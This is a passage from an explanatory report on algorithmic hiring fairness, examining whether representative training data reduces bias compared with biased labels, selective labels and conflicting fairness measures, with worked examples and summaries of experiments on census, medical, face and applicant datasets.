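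Part of the remaining difference was concentrated among executives and managers, where the model missed 41 per cent of high-earning women and 16 per cent of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded facts may explain male managers' pay better than female managers'. If so, the remedy is to record more facts about managers' jobs.

How many people are enough depends on how much the model must learn about each group separately. *Representation Matters* works out a simple case in which experience, education and so on count equally for everyone, and only the starting score differs between groups. The expected squared error for a group is then approximately

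noise × (1 + 1 ÷ number of people in the group),

plus a part that shrinks as the whole file grows. With 200 women, having to learn their starting score separately adds only 0.5 per cent to the error. With 800 it adds about 0.1 per cent. But if the model had to learn fifty such quantities for women alone, 200 records would add roughly 25 per cent.

All three parts measure error against the labels, so a model could have no gap in any of them and still repeat the recruiters' prejudices. Chen and colleagues state that historical bias in labels is outside the scope of their work.

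### When group shares matter

If the same rule is best for both groups, a model can learn it from one group alone, as Blum and Stangl (2019) point out in *Recovering from Biased Data*. Each group's share of the training data matters more when a feature means different things in different groups, as with the career gaps described earlier, and the model is too simple to account for the difference.

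Suppose the labels are accurate and half of the applicants without a career gap are suitable, whatever their sex. Among those with a gap, 10 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women are suitable, and gaps are equally common in both groups. A model that can't distinguish men's gaps from women's has to give everyone with a gap the same score:

- With 800 men and 200 women, the score is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18.
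- With 500 of each, it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30.

Balancing the training data raises the women's score, but leaves it well below the correct 0.50. It also moves the men's score further from the correct 0.10. A model with data on why people had taken time off could score both groups correctly, and each group's share of the training data would then matter little as long as it included enough people from each.

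Even when group shares matter, the best mix in the training data can differ from the mix in the applicant pool. *Representation Matters* derives the mix that minimises the average error over everyone the model will assess. In a simple case, the groups are equally hard to learn about, and the group-specific part of the error halves when the number of people from that group doubles. Each group's share of the data should then be proportional to the square root of its share of the pool. If the pool is 20 per cent female, the best training data is one-third female, so even an employer that cared only about overall accuracy would want a larger share of women in the data than in the pool.

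The effect of group shares is harder to predict when a developer takes an already trained model and adjusts it with a smaller set of examples. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose that the mix in the smaller set matters most for groups that the original model represents differently. They prove one version of this. If the original model represents two groups with the same label almost identically, and the developer retrains only the last step, changing the mix can't much change the difference in accuracy between them. In their experiments, a model for chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not the smaller set included any. A model for skin images was almost 10 per cent less accurate on pictures from one source when the smaller set included none from that source. They didn't test hiring data, but their results suggest that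 a count of men and women is a poor guide to whether a model needs more examples of either.

### More data with the same label bias

So far the labels have been accurate. Now suppose an employer has records of 800 past applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and half of each group is qualified. Past recruiters shortlisted all 400 qualified A applicants but only 70 of the 100 qualified B applicants, and they rejected every unqualified applicant. The CVs show who is qualified and contain a proxy that reveals each applicant's group.

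A well-fitted model gives qualified A applicants a score of 1.0, qualified B applicants 0.7 and everyone else 0. The employer then uses it to fill 400 places from a new pool with the same make-up. The 400 highest scores all belong to group A, so no B applicant gets a place. The equal opportunity gap rises from 30 percentage points under the recruiters to 100 under the model, even though the model estimated the average labels perfectly.

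The employer might respond by collecting four times as much data on group B, which would give it 800 people from each group. The precision of the B score depends on the number of qualified B applicants in the file:

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ number of qualified B applicants).

The standard error is 0.046 with 100 of them and 0.023 with 400. The employer can be more confident that the score is about 0.7, but all 400 places still go to group A.

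If the proxy were removed, the model's only input would be whether each applicant was qualified. Recruiters shortlisted 470 of the 500 qualified applicants in the original file, so the model would score every qualified applicant 0.94. If the employer drew lots among these applicants for the 400 places, on average 320 would go to A and 80 to B, which is 80 per cent of the qualified people in each group.

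A decision rule that passed everyone who scored above 0.5 would also work if the employer had no limit on places. All the qualified applicants would pass, even with the proxy. But this depends on how biased the recruiters were. If they had shortlisted only 40 of the 100 qualified B applicants, those applicants would score 0.4 and none would pass. As Blum and Stangl describe, once most qualified members of a group have negative labels, the rule that best fits the data rejects all of them.

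*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that removing a feature can make a model more accurate when the labels are biased. One of its conditions covers a feature that, like the proxy in the example, helps predict the label but has no relation to the true outcome given the model's other inputs. Removing the proxy lowers the total squared error over the original 1,000 applicants from 9 to 1.8 when measured against who was actually qualified, but raises it from 21 to 28.2 when measured against the recruiters' labels. An employer that chose between the two models by how well they matched past decisions would therefore choose the one that predicts qualification less accurately.

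In practice it can be very hard to remove a proxy. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which a language model had turned into lists of numbers for a scoring model to use. They added artificial bias in favour of men to the admissions scores, then changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender to see how the model responded. They prove that, if the bias in the labels depends only on gender,

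inherited bias = men's average advantage in the labels × how strongly the features reveal gender.

The last quantity was 0.91 in their data, on a scale where 1 would mean that changing the signs of gender completely changed the model's guess. If the labels gave men one extra point and took one from women, the model would reproduce about 1.8 points of that 2-point gap. The formula doesn't include the number of applications.

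Isley and colleagues warn that deleting signs of gender often leaves traces of it. They had more success when a language model rated each application on hundreds of expert-written criteria, such as coursework and work experience, and the scoring model saw only those ratings. This reduced the disparities and improved measures of the quality of those selected. The method changes the features without changing the sample of applicants.

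The employer could also change the training procedure by giving shortlisted B applicants more weight, so that they make up half of group B's total weight, as shortlisted applicants do in group A. In the example, this raises the score of qualified B applicants from 0.7 to about 0.81, which is still too low for them to get any of the 400 places.

Blum and Stangl show that requiring equal opportunity during training, which means the model must pass the same share of positively labelled people in each group, can do better. The model then recovers the correct rule despite the biased labels if, among other conditions, the groups really are equally qualified, recruiters wrongly rejected qualified people at random, and the data are plentiful. An employer would rarely know whether the first two conditions held.

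### Why past hires cannot represent all applicants

The parcel company could try to avoid its recruiters' prejudices by predicting managers' ratings instead, but only the 100 people it hired have ratings. Researchers use the term "selective labels problem" for cases like this, where an organisation learns the outcome only for people selected in an earlier decision.

Suppose 100 men apply with the same CV, and 50 of them would do well in the job. Interviewers are good at spotting those 50 and hire 30 men, of whom 27 do well. A model trained on ratings of the men hired learns a success rate of 90 per cent for this CV, although the rate among applicants is 50 per cent. If ten times as many men apply and the company hires in the same way, the model will learn the same wrong figure from 270 successes among 300 hires.

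Matching the hires to the applicant pool doesn't help either. The company could pick a set of hires with the same mix of sex, age, ethnicity and experience as its applicants, but they would still all be people who had impressed an interviewer. The file doesn't record what impressed the interviewer, so nobody can correct the sample for it.

Past prejudice against women can lead a model to score them higher than men. Suppose 100 women apply with the same CV as the men and are just as able, but interviewers demand more of women and hire only ten, all of whom do well. The model learns a success rate of 100 per cent for women and 90 per cent for men, so it scores women higher. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) calls this bias reversal and shows that the effect of past prejudice depends on what the model predicts and whose records it uses.

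| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Effect of greater prejudice against women in past hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | People hired | The model becomes more favourable to women |
| The hiring decision | All applicants | The model becomes less favourable to women |
| Job performance, with everyone rejected counted as a failure | All applicants | The model becomes less favourable to women |

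The model inherits the prejudice when it is trained on all applicants, even though that data is more representative than data on hires alone. This is no reason to train on hires, however, because the result for hires assumes that managers rate men and women fairly and that the model can see or infer applicants' sex. The result also only compares more and less prejudiced employers and doesn't show that either would get a fair model. Training on hires can even distort predictions in the opposite direction. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes how a model trained only on the women a firm hired could understate women's performance relative to men's. By the logic of the example, this would happen if interviewers had been less demanding of women.

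A direct remedy is to gather outcomes for people whom the old process would have turned away. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) simulated this for interview selection, using a Fortune 500 company's records. One model selected the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. A second, exploratory model also raised the scores of applicants whose chances were uncertain, and was then updated with the results. Black or Hispanic applicants made up 9.4 per cent of the recruiters' choices, 4.2 per cent of the first model's and 24.3 per cent of the exploratory model's. The company would have hired an estimated 32 per cent of the first model's choices and 27 per cent of the exploratory model's, compared with 10 per cent of the recruiters' choices.

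The study supports part of the case for representative data, because the exploring model favoured people unlike those in its records and performed well by doing so. But the label was whether the company would hire someone, which is still the company's own judgement. Li and colleagues also knew the outcomes only for people the company had interviewed, so they had to estimate the rest. And exploration wouldn't have helped group B in the earlier example, where even a generous allowance of two standard errors would raise a score of 0.7 only to about 0.79.

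Selective labels also complicate testing. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that for measures that need labels, such as the equal opportunity gap, the disparity among accepted people does not reliably indicate the disparity among everyone. Selection rates don't have this problem, because an employer can calculate them without knowing how anyone would have performed.

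### When measures of fairness conflict

Even with accurate labels for every applicant, a model may not be able to satisfy every measure of fairness. One common measure is calibration, which requires applicants with the same score to be equally likely to be qualified in each group. If 70 per cent of the A applicants with a score of 0.7 are qualified, then 70 per cent of the B applicants with that score should be too. Another is equal error rates, which requires that qualified applicants in each group are equally likely to fail and that unqualified applicants in each group are equally likely to pass.

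*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a calibrated score can average the same across two groups for qualified people, and likewise for unqualified people, only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The base rate here is the share of people in a group who are qualified.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that makes the reason easier to see. She was writing about tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, but it applies equally to hiring. It follows from simple counting:

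share of unqualified people who pass = (qualified ÷ unqualified applicants) × (unqualified ÷ qualified people among those who pass) × share of qualified people who pass.

In Napolitano's example, the tool passes 40 qualified people from the first group and 16 from the second. If 80 per cent of those who pass in each group are qualified, the tool must also pass 10 unqualified people from the first group and 4 from the second.

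| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Qualified people who pass | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unqualified people who pass | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Qualified people among those who pass | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Unqualified people in the first group are four times as likely to get through. Representative data can't change this, because it follows from the number of qualified people in each group. Better data may even make the conflict more obvious. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) show in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores. As the model gets closer to the best possible score, it moves further from equal error rates and equal selection rates.

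These theorems do not rule out a fair hiring model, though people sometimes take them to. The tool in the table has no equal opportunity gap, and a pass means the same thing in both groups. An employer that cares most about those two properties can have both. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not recommend how to settle such conflicts, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

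The conflict may also be small. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a model can approximately meet all their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but how near depends on how large a gap people will tolerate. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets in which researchers found many models that nearly met the conflicting criteria once they allowed small gaps.

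For hiring, the theorems' most important limit is that they concern true base rates, which employers don't know. In the example with 800 A and 200 B applicants, half of each group was qualified, but the recruiters' labels give a base rate of 50 per cent for A and 35 per cent for B. An employer that treated those figures as the true rates could conclude that mathematics made a gap unavoidable when its own recruiters had created it.

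### The case for representative test data

The case for representative data is strongest for testing. A company can't find out how a model treats women unless it tests the model on enough of them, and it can compare selection rates without labels.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for how many people such a test needs. Suppose a model passes 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. The company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and is willing to accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in

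people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385.

The formula is approximate, so about 390 people per group is a sensible target. A test on the parcel company's file of 160 men and 40 women would detect this difference only about one time in five. Testing the model on all 1,000 of the company's records would still give less than an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, because only 200 of those records are women's.

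The best test file also has a larger share of women than the applicant pool. The company needs about 770 people in total if it includes equal numbers of men and women, but nearly 1,200 if it keeps to 80 per cent men and 20 per cent women. It should still draw each group at random from its applicants, so that the men and women in the file are typical of those who apply.

Testing for an equal opportunity gap takes more people because it compares only qualified applicants. If half the applicants are qualified, detecting a difference between pass rates of 50 and 40 per cent among them takes about 770 applicants per group. Narrow groups require an even larger pool. Women over fifty make up 12 of the parcel company's 1,000 applicants, and at that rate the company would need about 32,000 applications to find 385 of them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that when a group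 has only a few people in the data, a test may be inconclusive however large the gap appears. Real samples are often small, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) included positions for which as few as 30 applicants had reported their race.

Testing a model on a large test set can still fail to reveal label bias. In the example with groups A and B, the recruiters shortlisted 70 per cent of qualified B applicants, and the model scores these applicants at 0.7. The score is perfectly calibrated against the recruiters' labels, even though all of these applicants are qualified.

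The equal opportunity gap can be just as misleading. Suppose the 30 qualified B applicants whom the recruiters rejected had all attended the same college, and no A applicants had. With enough data, a model will learn to reject people from that college. If the company tests the model on new applicants labelled by the same recruiters, the model will pass everyone they labelled as suitable, 400 A applicants and 70 B applicants. The measured gap is zero, while the true gap is 30 percentage points. With ten times as many test records labelled this way, the measured gap would still be zero, and the company would be more confident in it.

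The model passes 50 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B, which would at least be a reason to check for bias. But the labels would seem to justify the gap, because they mark a smaller share of B applicants as suitable. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone can't settle whether such a difference in suitability is real or comes from biased labels. Finding out almost always takes experts in the field and may take a dedicated experiment.

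One such experiment changes the signs of group membership on a CV to see whether the score moves, as Isley and colleagues did with gender. In the original example, a qualified applicant's score would rise from 0.7 to 1.0 when the proxy changed from B to A, which would expose the problem without any labels. But it wouldn't show the cause. Isley and colleagues prove that a model trained on accurate labels can also fail this test if it lacks a relevant fact about applicants and uses gender as a substitute. The experiment could also miss the bias against the college, because changing the name on a CV doesn't change the college. To find that bias, the company would need someone other than its recruiters to assess the 30 people they turned down.

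## Experiments on standard datasets: removing people compared with corrupting labels

In theory, extra records reduce random error but leave label bias in place. To measure how much harm missing people and wrong labels each do in practice, researchers can damage a copy of a dataset in a controlled way, train a model on it and test the model on unaltered records. Ceccon and colleagues did this for both problems in 2025.

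### How the comparison worked

They used seven public datasets. Five are tables of facts:

- Adult holds American census records from 1994, and the model predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000.
- Folktables comes from a more recent census survey, and the model predicts whether someone has a job.
- German covers bank loans, and the model predicts who is a good credit risk.
- Compas covers criminal defendants, and the model predicts who will not reoffend.
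- Crime covers American communities, and the model predicts which have little violent crime.

The other two datasets contain medical images. One has chest X-rays labelled for fourteen conditions, and the other has photographs of skin conditions, including tumours.

In each dataset the researchers picked a historically disadvantaged group. They used Adult twice, once for women and once for unmarried people, which makes eight comparisons. They then either deleted 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the group's training records at random, or kept all the records and changed the same percentages of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. A woman who earned $60,000, for example, might be relabelled as a low earner. For the medical images, the "favourable" label is that the patient has the condition, because a missed diagnosis means no treatment.

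The models for the five tables did not use the protected characteristic as an input. The researchers ran every experiment ten times and measured the equal opportunity gap on undamaged test data.

### What did more harm

The table gives the average gap in percentage points. A larger number is worse for the disadvantaged group.

| Dataset and group | No damage | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
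|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Compas, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime, non-white communities | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German, people of 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin images, dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

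Deleting most of a group made little difference to the gap. In the Adult dataset, the gap for women stayed close to 8 points until every woman was removed, then rose to 21. Removing every woman from the chest X-ray data raised the gap from 1 point to 6. In the other six comparisons, even removing the whole group produced no statistically significant increase.

Corrupting labels did much more damage than removing people. In the Adult dataset, changing a fifth of the favourable labels for women reduced the share of high-earning women whom the model recognised from 53 to 40 per cent, the same effect as deleting every woman. Changing all the favourable labels reduced it to 5 per cent. Overall balanced accuracy, which averages the share of high earners and the share of low earners that a model gets right, fell only from 77 to 73 per cent.

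Equal percentages of missing people and changed labels aren't equally severe, however. A dataset can easily lack 80 per cent of the women it should contain, but recruiters who wrongly rejected 80 per cent of capable women would be extraordinarily prejudiced. It is fairer to compare removing 80 per cent of the group with changing 20 per cent of labels, the mildest label bias tested. The gap was still larger with the changed labels in seven of the eight comparisons, and equal in the eighth. Changing 20 per cent of labels increased the gap by a statistically significant amount in four of the eight.

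The number of people who remained also matters. Adult is so large that roughly 2,000 women were left in the training data after the researchers deleted 80 per cent of them, whereas the parcel company has only 200. So the experiment suggests that a group's share can fall a long way without harm if its numbers stay high, but it is weak evidence about the company's 12 women over fifty. German, by contrast, covers only 1,000 loans, so each test included about 11 creditworthy people aged 25 or under. The measured gap varied widely from run to run, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

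The results for complete removal also depend on the type of model. The table's figures for the five non-medical datasets come from logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. With two other types of model, deleting every woman from Adult widened the gap more than moderate label bias did. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, deleting the women raised the gap from 10 points to 30, while changing a fifth of the labels raised it to 20. With the other type, the gaps were 25 and 18 points respectively.

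The last few women in Adult may matter so much because one column records each person's family role, including "husband" and "wife". A model trained only on men can learn that husbands tend to earn more, but it has no data on wives. Even a modest number of women would supply that data. Ceccon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Removing unmarried people made the gap smaller instead. The share of unmarried high earners that the model classified correctly rose from 29 to 37 per cent. Only 7 per cent of unmarried people in Adult earned more than $50,000, compared with 45 per cent of married people, so a model trained only on married people probably predicts higher incomes for everyone.

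### Why strong proxies make label bias worse

Wrong labels did much more harm in some datasets than in others, and differences in proxy strength explain much of this variation. Proxy strength, measured as described earlier, ranges from 0.5 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Dataset and group | Proxy strength | Rise in gap when all favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 47 points |
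| Adult, unmarried people | 0.99 | 27 points |
| Crime, non-white communities | 0.98 | 34 points |
| Adult, women | 0.93 | 47 points |
| Skin images, dark skin | 0.89 | 19 points |
| German, people of 25 or under | 0.79 | 18 points |
| Compas, Black defendants | 0.69 | −2 points |
| Folktables, non-white people | 0.68 | 4 points |

If the proxies are strong, a model can learn that the unfavourable labels belong to one group and lower only that group's scores. If they are weak, the model can't distinguish the groups, so it lowers everyone's scores.

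A small gap can therefore occur when a model performs badly for both groups. When the researchers changed all the favourable labels of Black defendants in Compas, the share of non-reoffending Black defendants whom the model correctly identified fell from 68 to 7 per cent. For white defendants it fell from 85 to 22 per cent. The gap hardly changed because the model now missed most non-reoffending defendants in both groups. Another type of model correctly identified none in either group, so its equal opportunity gap was zero.

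The researchers then weakened the proxies by repeatedly deleting the feature most closely related to gender and retraining. As the proxies weakened, wrong labels had less effect on the gap. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a short version of the study by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, gives the figures for each step. Adult began with 13 features and a proxy strength of 0.93. Deleting one feature lowered this to 0.87, but reaching 0.57 took seven deletions. An employer that suspects its labels are wrong could reduce the damage this way, but it would have to discard much of what it knows about applicants.

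### Whether a group is better off left out

Ceccon and colleagues also argue that leaving a disadvantaged group out of the training data entirely may be better for that group than including it with even fairly weak label bias. They compared the gap after removing the whole group with the gap after keeping everyone and changing a fifth of the favourable labels. Removing the group gave the smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons.

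That is weak support, because in five of those six the difference was smaller than one standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between runs. For women in Adult, omission was better by 1 point with a standard deviation of 8, and in Crime it was better by 11 points with a standard deviation of 17. Some of these differences may still be real, since an average of ten runs varies less than a single run. But the runs drew on the same records, so they aren't ten independent tests.

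The exception was unmarried people in Adult, where leaving them out was 13 points better than including them with biased labels, with a standard deviation of 6. But leaving them out also helped by 7 points when the labels were correct, so label bias explains only about half of the benefit. With the random forest, leaving women out of Adult was 10 points worse than including them with biased labels.

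Leaving women out of the training data is much easier to justify when label bias is severe. When 80 per cent of favourable labels were changed, the gap for women reached 52 points in Adult and 40 in the chest X-rays, compared with 21 and 6 when the data contained no women. If an employer's recruiters had rejected most capable women, a model trained only on men's records might treat women better than one trained on everyone's.

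Employers have other choices, though, such as having old CVs reassessed. A dataset with no women would also fail Article 10 under any interpretation. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as a blanket excuse for neglecting inclusion. They recommend that developers who have little well-labelled data from a disadvantaged group use it for testing before training.

### How far the results apply to hiring

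None of the seven datasets contains CVs or hiring decisions. Folktables comes closest in subject, but it records whether people have jobs, not whether an employer should hire them.

Ceccon and colleagues call their test data "unbiased", by which they mean random samples of the original dataset, so any bias in the original labels remains. The experiments therefore measure the harm from label bias that the researchers added, and the "no damage" column may understate how badly a model treats a group whose labels were already unfair.

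Artificial errors may also behave differently from real ones. The researchers chose at random which favourable labels to change, whereas recruiters' mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern, such as marking down women with career gaps. A model could learn that pattern from the gaps alone, even if it had no other way of telling men from women, so weak proxies may offer less protection in hiring than they did in these experiments. The researchers also removed women from Adult at random, so those left were typical of those removed, but the women who never applied to the parcel company may differ from those who did.

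### Collecting more data with biased labels

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) reports an earlier experiment on what happens while a developer is still collecting data. The experiment started with the records of five men and five women from the Adult dataset and added 200 more labeled records, one at a time.

The researchers treated recorded income as a biased stand-in for something an employer might care about more, such as skill. Nobody knows the true skill of the people in Adult, so the researchers simulated it by changing enough women's labels from low to high that equal shares of men and women counted as successful. They could then test each model against both recorded income and the simulated labels.

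Collecting more data shrank the difference in accuracy between men and women when accuracy was measured against recorded income, but widened it when accuracy was measured against the simulated true labels. The recorded labels also made the model look less accurate for men when it was actually less accurate for women, so a developer trying to help the group with the worse results would have gathered more data on men.

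The researchers tried five ways of choosing which record to add next, three of them designed to reduce unfairness, and found similar patterns with all five. The method that looked fairest by recorded income was the least fair when measured against the simulated truth.

They repeated the exercise with 1,471 tweets, each rated as offensive or inoffensive by about ten crowd workers. The biased label was the rating from whichever of those workers was most biased against African American English. The true label was the majority vote in an earlier set of ratings by people who had been told to consider the context. The measured gap again shrank while the real one grew.

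Both tests are deliberately harsh, since one simulates the truth and the other selects the most biased raters. A model trained on ten records has learned very little, so the real gap grows partly because the model gets better at predicting biased labels with more data. The researchers say their findings don't mean that collecting data is unproductive in itself.

### Where better coverage helped: faces

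The best-known evidence for representative data comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The products misclassified 21 to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

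Unbalanced training data are a plausible explanation. In two public face datasets from the period, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin. But the three companies did not disclose their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could only infer the cause. They did find evidence against another explanation, that the African photographs were of poorer quality. The products misclassified 24 to 36 per cent of the darker-skinned women in South Africa's official portraits, even though those portraits were consistent and clear.

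All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. When auditors repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates fell from 21 points to under 2 at Microsoft, from 34 to 4 at Face++ and from 34 to 17 at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos, also new to the audit, misclassified 22.5 per cent.

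Companies can close large gaps quickly once someone measures them. More varied training photographs may well have helped, but the companies could also have redesigned their models or changed the cut-off between "male" and "female". The auditors saw only the products' outputs, so they could not tell what had changed.

In a controlled experiment, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (*WIDER-FAIR*, 2026) trained a model to find faces in photographs, leaving one ethnic group out of the training data at a time while keeping the number of images constant. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did not make the model worse at finding them. But leaving out Black faces reduced the share of Black faces it found to 83.5 per cent, from about 86 per cent when Asian or Indian faces were left out instead.

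That supports the case for coverage, but the effect is small compared with the gaps in *Gender Shades*, which concerned a different task. The figures are averages of only three training runs, and a single person judged everyone's ethnicity by eye. The model was also worse at detecting Black faces than others, even when its training data included Black faces.

The same researchers left one sex at a time out of the training data. Without women's faces, the share of women's faces that the model found fell from 76 to 74.5 per cent. The model had been better at finding women to begin with, so the gap between the sexes narrowed, and a regulator who looked only at the gap would have counted this as progress.

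### Medical images

Evidence from medical images is more mixed. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, removing every woman from the X-ray training data reduced the share of women's conditions that the model detected from 44 to 39 per cent. For skin images, the model's balanced accuracy was about the same for people with light and dark skin before the researchers deleted any data, but 3 points lower for people with dark skin after they deleted only a fifth of that group. These effects are much smaller than those of wrong labels, but they are statistically significant, and adding the missing patients would be a sensible remedy.

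Alloula and colleagues found that the kind of balance that improves a model may be unrelated to protected groups. They adapted two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. Balancing the new training images by gender or race had little effect. Balancing them by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average accuracy across the groups concerned by two to three percentage points. They also cite two earlier studies in which accuracy on women's medical images stayed level, and sometimes fell, as the share of women in the data rose.

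In the paper's own experiments, the mix of the data had a stronger effect when a whole model was trained from scratch than when only its last step was adjusted. An employer that builds its own model may therefore have more reason to worry about the mix than one that makes small adjustments to an existing model.

### When a group needs its own examples

Alloula and colleagues illustrate the difference with coloured pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a model to tell odd numbers from even ones, then varied the mix of pictures in a second round of training. The model's accuracy on green digits stayed about the same whether that round contained many of them or few, but its accuracy on high digits dropped sharply when they became scarce. Colour has no bearing on whether a number is odd, but shape does, and learning the shape of a 3 doesn't help the model decide whether an 8 is even.

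Skin tone is in some ways like the shape of the digit, because it changes the image the model has to interpret. Buolamwini and Gebru add that default camera settings often suit lighter skin better. Hiring data contain both kinds of feature. A forklift licence probably means the same on a man's CV as on a woman's, but a model may need examples from people with career gaps or foreign qualifications to learn what those features mean. The evidence on faces is most relevant to automated video interviews, where the software may have to process faces and accents unlike those in its training data before it can assess what a candidate says.

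Labels are also more reliable in some of these fields than in others. Whether a photograph contains a face is close to a plain fact, and Buolamwini and Gebru could check gender against politicians' names and titles. Each new correctly labelled picture therefore gives the model accurate information about the group, but a recruiter's decision on a new CV may not. Medicine falls somewhere in between, since even instruments can be biased. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky cite research in which a device that measures blood oxygen missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

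Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison by Ceccon and colleagues since 2025, or published a direct rebuttal. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of software that scores the work of students who are still learning English, points to a kind of underrepresentation that the earlier experiments did not cover. These students' high-scoring answers made up only 3.76 per cent of their responses and less than 1 per cent of all responses, and the paper treats that shortage as a source of bias in itself.

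If a file contains plenty of women but very few successful ones, a model may associate signs of being a woman with failure, even if every label is correct. Deleting people at random doesn't create this problem, because it removes successful and unsuccessful members of a group alike. The parcel company has 200 women in its file but hired only 12 of them. It would have to count its records by outcome as well as by sex to spot such a shortage.

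## Experiments on hiring data: rebalancing applicants and retraining

A company with too few successful women in its records could duplicate those women's records. Developers call this oversampling, and it is popular because it needs no new applicants. Duplication can change both the number of women in the data and the share of them who succeeded.

Suppose the parcel company's recruiters shortlisted 400 of the 800 men and 60 of the 200 women. The company could add three copies of every woman's record to the training data, or it could copy only the shortlisted women's records until women in the data were shortlisted at the same rate as men.

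| File | Men | Women | Women shortlisted | Women's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All women copied | 800 | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| Only shortlisted women copied | 800 | 280 | 140 | 50% |

Representativeness concerns only the size of the group. Raising the women's pass rate to 50 per cent makes the data a less accurate record of what the recruiters decided, which may be good if they were prejudiced.

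### Copying successful applicants

*Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023) tested both changes on the records of 2,501 applicants for service jobs at one American organisation. The applicants had answered five interview questions on video and filled in a questionnaire about traits such as sociability and work ethic. The label was whether the organisation passed them to the next stage. It passed 60 per cent of white applicants, 46 per cent of Black applicants and 37 per cent of Hispanic applicants, which gives impact ratios of 0.77 for Black applicants and 0.62 for Hispanic applicants.

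The researchers copied Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed until the impact ratios in the training data reached 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 or 1.4. At 1.4, minority applicants in the file passed 40 per cent more often than white ones. For comparison, they lowered the ratios to 0.6 by removing some minority applicants who had passed. In half of these altered files, they also made the three groups equal in size. They trained models on the files using eleven learning methods and fourteen sets of features, and repeated everything on three splits of the data, which produced 9,702 models. They left the test records unaltered and passed the highest-scoring half of the applicants in them.

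The table shows the most accurate model for each kind of input. Accuracy is the share of applicants for whom the model's decision matched the organisation's. A model that rejected every applicant would have had an accuracy of 50.6 per cent.

| Input | Training data | Accuracy | Black/white impact ratio | Hispanic/white impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | As recorded | 60.2% | 0.627 | 0.674 |
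| Questionnaire | Equal pass rates | 58.7% | 0.715 | 0.720 |
| Interviews | As recorded | 69.6% | 0.712 | 0.625 |
| Interviews | Equal pass rates | 69.7% | 0.742 | 0.647 |
| Both | As recorded | 70.6% | 0.715 | 0.611 |
| Both | Equal pass rates | 69.3% | 0.747 | 0.649 |

Equalising the pass rates helped only a little. In the most accurate model, which used both inputs, the ratios rose by 0.03 to 0.04 and accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. The ratios rose almost as much in the interview model, which lost no accuracy. Only the questionnaire model improved more, and its predictions were not much better than guessing.

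When the researchers rebalanced the files further, to a ratio of 1.4, and retrained the most accurate model, its impact ratio for all non-white applicants together rose from 0.69 to 0.79, still just under the four-fifths threshold. Its accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

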